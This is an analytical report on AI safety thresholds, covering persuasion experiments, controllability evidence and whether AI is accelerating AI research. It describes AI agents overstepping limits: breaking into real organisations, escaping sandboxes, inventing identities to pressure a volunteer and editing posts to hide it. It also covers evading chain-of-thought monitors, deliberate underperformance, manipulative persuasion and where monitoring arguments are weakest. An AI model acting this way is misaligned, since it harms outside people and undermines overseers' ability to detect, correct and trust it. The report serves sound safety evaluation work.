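The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a chatbot uses invented statistics to frighten a woman into taking a blood-pressure drug that she needs. This is manipulation by the process definition but harmless by the outcome definition. Now suppose another chatbot uses only true facts to talk a retired man into an investment that ruins him. This is harmful by the outcome definition, even though the process may have been rational.

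### What Google DeepMind tested

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people recruited online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot. Google DeepMind told the chatbot to win them over to a position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

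Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the alert threshold, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The comparison between the two models shows that the ability to persuade had not grown much, but it can't show whether that ability was already high.

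Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, apparently without becoming any more effective. Akbulut and colleagues tested the model on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They similarly found that how often the model tried to manipulate people did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on people.

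King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health topics, and that success in one subject did not predict success in another. She also cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

These tests count every change of mind, whether the model achieved it by trickery or by a good argument, which limits their use in judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A high score would show that a model is influential, but not how much of its influence was manipulation.

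The verdict is also getting old. In July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on ordinary political argument. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

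The most persuasive commercial model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's views by almost 12 points on average, which is different from 12% of people changing sides. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 52, or a few people might have moved a long way while most didn't move at all. Some of the change may also have come from people who already supported the policy, such as someone who moved from 80 to 92.

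GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text. Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to provide information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different later training.

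This is a problem for developers who test only their largest models. In one experiment, a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the full system could not run on a laptop. But the result suggests that a group with modest resources could build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier developer's permission.

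### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In the next set of experiments, models competed against people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about ten UK policy issues. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

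| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

No individual debater or online worker had an estimated persuasive effect as high as the AI average. The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed them what it would have written in their place. They used more facts after the coaching, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough that it could be due to chance.

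The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Altman's "superhuman persuasion" may therefore depend less on insight into people than on writing more, faster.

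The last experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers, from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much. (The June version of the preprint gave nearly three times.)

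The gap of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is solid, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio between them is much less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would have raised about 11 times as much as the canvassers at the low end of that range and 2.3 times as much at the high end.

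Typing may also have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of their experience is in talking to people. The experiments also didn't let anyone paste in prepared answers, which a real fundraiser on a chat line might do. They show that AI is the better persuader in text, where much campaigning now happens, but they didn't test doorstep conversations.

### How long the change lasts

A claim that AI is a powerful persuader may be about how much it changes people's views, how long the change lasts, how many people it reaches, or how much it costs to persuade each person. A model can do very well on one of these and badly on another.

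In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 team recontacted its participants in September, five to ten months after most of them had taken part. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

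Most of the change seems to fade early, but a small part seems to last. If the remaining effect shrank by 60% every month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The follow-up found about 15%. The two studies used different models, and the follow-up was not preregistered, so the shape of the decline is only a rough guess.

A persuasive effect that disappears within a month is too brief to change a country's values, but it can still influence an election if a campaign talks to people shortly before the vote. Repeated conversations might also renew or strengthen the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

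### How many people, and at what price

Neither study measured reach, because the researchers recruited all the participants. Reach can easily matter more than persuasiveness. A message that is half as persuasive but reaches ten times as many people has five times the total effect.

A small effect per conversation can change many votes if each conversation costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in every 100 changes a vote, whether a canvasser or a model does the talking, and that the canvasser costs £30 per conversation and the model 10 pence. (The canvassers in the experiments earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute chat, which is probably more than most campaigns pay.) Each changed vote would then cost £3,000 with canvassers and £10 with the model. With £1 million, a campaign could change about 333 votes using canvassers or 100,000 using the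 model.

But winning 100,000 votes would take 10 million conversations, and the campaign would have to find people willing to have them. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. If the campaign had to spend £3 to get each person to talk, a vote would cost £3,300 through a canvasser and £310 through the model. The campaign's £1 million would then win about 3,200 votes through the model, which is far short of 100,000 but still more than ten times what canvassers could win.

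Most of the model's cost in this second case is the cost of getting people's attention, which a better model would not reduce. A company whose chatbot already has millions of daily users would pay little of this, so the cost of persuasion may depend more on who already has an audience than on who has the best model.

### Whether the experiments carry over

The most common objection is that people in experiments listen because they are paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues raise it in both papers, noting that the long, factual conversations that work best may be the hardest to have outside a survey. In the 2025 study, people could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven on average. So they were willing to talk about politics with an AI for longer than the fee required, though they had already signed up for a study, unlike someone scrolling on a phone.

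Participants may also have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The later experiments make this less likely, because people gave away real money and some of the change in attitudes lasted for months. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and people who know they are talking to a machine might resist more. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

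Each conversation in these experiments argued for a single position, but real voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and newspapers. If two campaigns used the same model on the same people, much of the effect might cancel out, but not if one side had a better model or more access to voters. Even with equal access, the companies that make the models could decide which positions their models will argue for.

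*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics, though less often on clearly harmful ones. GPT and Claude models have since improved by this measure, while Gemini has got worse.

The hardest objection to answer is that good arguments are supposed to change minds. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. If someone changes her view of a housing policy because she has learned ten true things about housing, calling that manipulation seems perverse.

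The most persuasive models made more inaccurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

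In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, participants would have had about 23 seconds to judge each one. Akbulut and colleagues say rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, and nobody can scrutinise much at that speed. But their definition of manipulation requires a deliberate attempt to get around a person's reason, and a model that is careless with facts may not be making such an attempt. The experiments therefore show something worse than honest argument, but not clearly manipulation.

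### Which written thresholds the evidence could meet

OpenAI has no persuasion threshold, so no experimental result could put a model over one. The EU's ban applies to harmful practices, so a laboratory result can't breach it, but a company could by using the tested chatbot to exploit vulnerable people.

The evidence meets parts of Google's definition. In text, models change beliefs systematically, since they were more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues and with nearly every group studied. They also change behaviour. Whether they do so "substantially" depends on when researchers measure the effect, since a shift of 13 points is large and one of 2 points is small. However, donating £1 to Save the Children is not a high-stakes decision and is arguably beneficial, and neither study shows a route to severe harm.

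As in biology, researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle the question. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they use small stakes as a stand-in. Anyone concluding that a model has reached Google's level would have to rely partly on an estimate of what the same influence could do in, say, an election or a vaccination campaign. Such estimates are easy to dispute because many other things affect how people vote and whether they get vaccinated.

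The evidence comes closest to meeting the Carnegie tripwire, which is based on the number of changed votes or other actions per dollar. The charity experiment randomised the comparison between AI and canvassers and measured an action. The AI raised more per conversation and almost certainly cost less to run than a canvasser on £140 an hour. To meet the tripwire, a study would also need to measure the cost per person, including the cost of getting people to talk, and test an action with more than £1 at stake.

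## Controllability: whether models can and do act outside human oversight

A controllability threshold concerns what a model might do without being asked, such as breaking into a company during a test or copying itself onto a computer its developer isn't monitoring. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in 2026, so nobody disputes that models sometimes exceed their limits. People disagree about whether a model could do this so severely, or for so long, that humans could not correct the problem.

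### Ability, propensity and containment

Controllability depends on what a model could do unnoticed, what it tends to do, and whether monitoring and containment would stop it. A model poses little danger if it never tries to evade oversight or is always caught in time. Containment often means a sandbox, a sealed-off set of computers where a model can work without access to anything outside.

Ability, propensity and containment are hard to assess separately. A model that gets better at hiding its actions is harder to monitor, which also makes its tendencies harder to assess, because developers learn about them mainly by observing what the model does.

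Tests of self-replication illustrate the limits of measuring ability alone. In these tests, a model tries to obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep the copy running. Success would show that the model could escape from an unattended system, but not that it would ever try, or that its developer would fail to notice the transfer of such enormous files. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't keep a copy of itself running is unlikely to escape in that way.

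### How the written definitions combine them

Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness depends only on a model's abilities. A model reaches it once the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control. Google defines situational awareness as a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. Google considers the model's propensities and the company's defences only afterwards, in periodic assessments of the remaining risk. These assessments include internal use of the model, since a misaligned model could do damage before any customer had access to it.

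Google ties severe misalignment risk to its critical levels for AI research because it believes models that can speed up or automate that research could do the most damage. A model could therefore be very good at evading oversight and still not reach any of Google's critical levels.

Anthropic starts from a scenario rather than a level of ability. In the scenario, a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic then estimates the risk directly and gives it a rating, such as "low", rather than judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

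The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the code, developers should consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the tools and oversight around it. They have to define the levels of risk themselves, so two companies could both follow the code and set different levels.

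OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for control, but the company addresses the subject as part of its work on cyber risk. OpenAI says that safeguards for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra must protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Under this approach, a model that can break into well-protected systems needs close supervision even if all its users are honest.

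### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's August risk report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, which the company used only internally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide posted on LessWrong, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively sabotage it. It could plant code or training data to help a later misaligned model. It could also copy itself out of the company, keep running undetected inside it, or interfere with other leading AI developers or governments.

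The guide summarises Anthropic's judgements on the three factors it multiplies for each kind of misalignment roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Harm if nobody stops it | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Severe, hidden and present almost everywhere | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Severe, hidden and present only in some circumstances | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with likelihood | Low |

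Anthropic thinks the known misalignment in its models is mostly overreach, meaning they sometimes go too far in trying to do a task well. It has seen no sign that they secretly pursue other goals. The low figures for hidden misalignment depend heavily on models being bad at acting covertly, because a model that could deliberately undermine Anthropic's checks would produce the same clean results as a harmless one.

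Anthropic's case for prevention has four steps. A misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. To use invented numbers, if monitors cover half of a model's work and catch 40% of the bad actions there, each attempt has a 20% chance of being caught. The chance that they miss all of ten independent attempts is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

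With only one attempt, the chance is 80%. The chain is therefore weakest against a model that needs to succeed just once, or that can identify which half of its work is unmonitored. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, expecting it to come from a model copying itself outside the company or hiding inside it, and thinks it would probably stop either before the harm occurred. If severe misalignment were present almost everywhere, Anthropic claims only that it would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm, and it relies on such misalignment being improbable.

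Anthropic also argues that little risk comes from routes outside its list of eight. The guide calls this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of other routes. In July, at the UK's AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which does not fit neatly into any of the eight routes. The attempt was far from catastrophic, but it suggests that such a list can miss routes.

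### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had used the lower rating for almost a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, "but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep the risk that low.

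The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise the rating to "low" in August made the company less sure of its assumptions. They did not directly raise the estimated harm, because they did not come close to a catastrophe by any of the eight routes. According to the LessWrong guide, the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would arise only if someone deliberately trained a model to be misaligned.

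The argument also lacked some evidence, because when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of what Mythos 5 did at AISI. It had already asked Mythos 5 to review a draft, though. The Next Web reports that the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes, and Mythos 5 began it by acknowledging a conflict of interest. A review like this might catch an honest mistake, but it is weak evidence that models aren't hiding anything, since a model that was hiding something couldn't be relied on to report it.

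### METR's investigation of four companies

METR studied the same question from outside. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, which was published on 19 May and covers February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them, so METR could judge the risk inside each company rather than the risk from one model at its release.

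METR asked whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

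The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent like this might well start a rogue deployment and then fail to keep it hidden.

METR judged motive mainly from real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it in private. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, such as those by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, whose simulations include agents covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. These demonstrations show that models will sometimes do such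 things when a scenario pushes them to, but they are a poor guide to how often models do so in ordinary work, because researchers choose the scenarios.

To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside the company and played the part of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but planned this in private notes. Monitors that could read those notes would have caught the scheme almost at once. Current models plan in a written chain of thought, which monitors can read, and METR found that the models depend on it for hard tasks. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

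That reassurance depends on models writing down their plans. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. Because OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, these results show ability rather than propensity, but they still weaken the kind of argument that both METR and Anthropic had relied on a few months earlier.

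### The incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

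This incident is evidence of all three parts. The agents were able to break into a real company. About 700 took part, too many to dismiss the attack as one agent's odd behaviour, but they influenced one another, so their decisions weren't independent. Containment also failed. OpenAI says later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers were better protected than outsiders were during OpenAI's own test, and a company that assessed only the risks of its released products would have missed the danger.

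On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. These cases are good evidence that the models can break into real systems and that containment failed. They are weaker evidence that the models are inclined to act outside human oversight, because a model told to attack a simulated network may mistake a real computer for part of the exercise.

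Anthropic found the three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in every 47,000. The rate could be far higher among runs where the model had an opportunity to reach a real organisation, since most of the runs may not have given it one.

The best-documented incident happened at AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cyber challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

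AISI stresses that no model broke out of its sandbox. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured task also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed. The misconfiguration does not explain every case, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

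The AISI incident is mainly evidence of propensity. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, while Sol did so in one of 35. A gap that large would be unusual if the two models were equally inclined to overreach, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the rate of about one in five runs is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

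AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional. Whatever the agents believed, a programmer they contacted who ran the code would still have had an infected computer.

The evidence on stealth is mixed. The agents deceived people on the internet, but AISI found no attempt to break into its own systems. The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Once general security monitoring raised an alert, staff stopped the runs within an hour and could reconstruct what had happened from the records. Anthropic's claim about covert ability concerns the developer's own oversight, so the incident does not refute it.

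*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 4 August 2026) reported that a second tester had found cases in which the two companies' models tried to compromise outside systems. Several organisations with different test environments had by then seen similar behaviour, so it is hard to blame one badly designed test.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that seem to conflict

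After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether its models would do something similar again. It used the hardest tasks from the original cyber test, some of them possibly unsolvable, and placed decoy targets in the security systems around them. A model could attempt the task honestly or go after the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused to approve one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

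AISI's results on Astra look very different. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported on 28 September that a pre-release version completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The attacks were simulated, and nobody had asked for them. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, says that in outside tests described in OpenAI's system card, Astra also created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then continued without human approval. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out.

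OpenAI's figures count attempts, while AISI's count completed attacks. A model's rate of completed attacks is how often it tries multiplied by how often those attempts succeed. To use invented numbers, if Sol tried in 63% of AISI's runs and succeeded in 10% of those attempts, while Astra tried in 32% and succeeded in 90%, Sol would complete an attack in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%. Astra's much greater cyber skill could explain why it completed more attacks than Sol in AISI's test, even if it was less inclined to misbehave.

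Skill can't explain the whole difference, however, because a model can't complete an attack without attempting it. Astra must have tried in at least 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with none of OpenAI's. The temptations were different. OpenAI's decoys were part of the security systems around a test, much like the targets in the Hugging Face attack, and its other test involved an explicit refusal. In AISI's simulation, the targets included software that outsiders maintained. A model may learn to leave its own test environment alone without learning to leave outsiders' software alone. It may also obey an explicit refusal but still take advantage when its instructions don't mention an action.

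Switched-off safeguards probably explain little, because neither test had cyber filters blocking the model. The model version may matter more, since AISI tested Astra before release and OpenAI may have trained it further. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's decoys as a test. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A clean result could also be partly due to chance. For example, a model that made no attempts in 100 tests could still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

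How often Sol misbehaved depended heavily on the set-up. Sol went for forbidden targets in 56% of OpenAI's tests, completed an attack in 6.3% of AISI's simulated runs, and acted outside its limits in about 3% of the July runs. None of these figures is Sol's true rate of misbehaviour, because no model has a single rate that applies to every task. Astra's rate of zero is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour it tested for, but AISI's result is good evidence that the correction did not extend to every similar situation.

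OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These simulations are closer to ordinary work than either of the other tests. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, some of the improvement may not be real. If a monitor caught 60% of Sol's misbehaviour and 30% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly.

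### A shelved release and falling rates

This progress did not carry over to the next version of Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a safety test can stop a release, and that good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a closely related successor.

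Anthropic's published figures have improved. It put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Escaping the weakened sandbox took little skill, so the test mostly measures propensity to escape. The high figure for Mythos 5 fits what AISI saw that model do in July, which suggests that the test measures a real tendency.

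The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, but 3.1% was still more than 50 escapes in Anthropic's test. A company that gave the model 100,000 similarly tempting tasks could expect about 3,100 escapes. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. The decline may also overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

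### What "crossed" could mean for control

By the summer of 2026, several models had knowingly gone beyond their limits to finish a task. If one such act were enough to cross a danger threshold, these models would have crossed it. No company uses a threshold that low, which is reasonable because a model would cross it by reading one forbidden file.

Google's wording is more demanding, but it requires only that the company cannot rule out a significant loss of control without extra protections. METR's spring findings make that hard to rule out for the best internal models if a small, short-lived rogue deployment counts as significant. If a deployment has to survive a determined shutdown to count, the findings suggest that it can be ruled out. The case for ruling out a significant loss of control is weaker now than in spring, because Astra can evade monitors when instructed to.

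The most serious meaning is that a model, given its actual tendencies and safeguards, could do severe harm that people could not stop or undo. No published evidence shows this. The agents in the July incidents were trying to finish their tasks, and people stopped them once they noticed. But AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

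A verdict in this last sense depends on where the model is running as well as on the model itself. Mythos 5 had the same abilities under Anthropic's monitoring as it did on AISI's computers, where it had open internet access and nobody was watching live, but the risk was different. A developer that calls a model controllable therefore has to specify the protections in place and reassess that verdict whenever they change.

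## AI research speed: a threshold on which a company and its reviewer differed

Checking whether people can keep a model within its limits takes time, and faster AI research leaves less of it. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and needs three months to test each one properly. If its research doubles in speed, the next model is ready just as the tests end, and staff may already be using the new model to build the one after it. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how AI research can speed itself up through a loop usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. A stronger model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and does even more.

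Anthropic gives two further reasons for having a threshold on research speed. Dangerous abilities in every other field could develop very quickly once research accelerates. Models might also be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, which could let a deceptive model tamper with the evidence about itself.

### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways the company can reach this threshold. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which was the subject of the 2026 dispute.

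Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Acceleration that comes from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company that each year uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so to double its rate the company would have to achieve about that much in a single year.

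The earlier rate is harder to determine. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before it had such help.

Anthropic reworded this threshold twice in the five months before the August risk report. In February the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold meant doubling progress in models' overall capabilities. Doubling progress is much harder, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

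The July change dealt with the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out, and AI restored it, then AI would have doubled the pace, but a plot of the models' abilities would still show a straight line. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not count, since a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

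The change made the threshold harder to reach a few weeks before the verdict on it, so it deserves some suspicion. But the reasoning behind it is sound if the aim is to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. The change also mattered less than it might have, because by November the argument was about whether progress had sped up compared with Anthropic's own past, the harder of the two comparisons.

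### What METR thought of the earlier evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its risk report that month, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low.

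METR reviewed that part of the report in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

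METR's more important criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A company could do research twice as fast while its staff still made every decision, and an assessment of only whether the model can replace the staff would miss this speedup.

METR accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. This is reasonable evidence about a model that has been in use for three months, but a company does not yet have such evidence when it decides whether to start using a new model. Readers could not easily check Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal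 tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic had not published.

In August, Anthropic judged that its pace had not yet doubled and rated the risk from automated research as low. As ai.rud.is points out, it was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

In September Anthropic began publishing a separate measure of how much of its AI research Claude leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, where "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This share measures who does the work rather than how fast the models improve, which is what the threshold concerns. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast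 (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with other tasks.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the resulting study on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

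The main public evidence is the trend in models' test scores over time. Anthropic combines each model's results on many tests into a single score, using its own version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. METR plotted these scores against time and found that the line was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three of these, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

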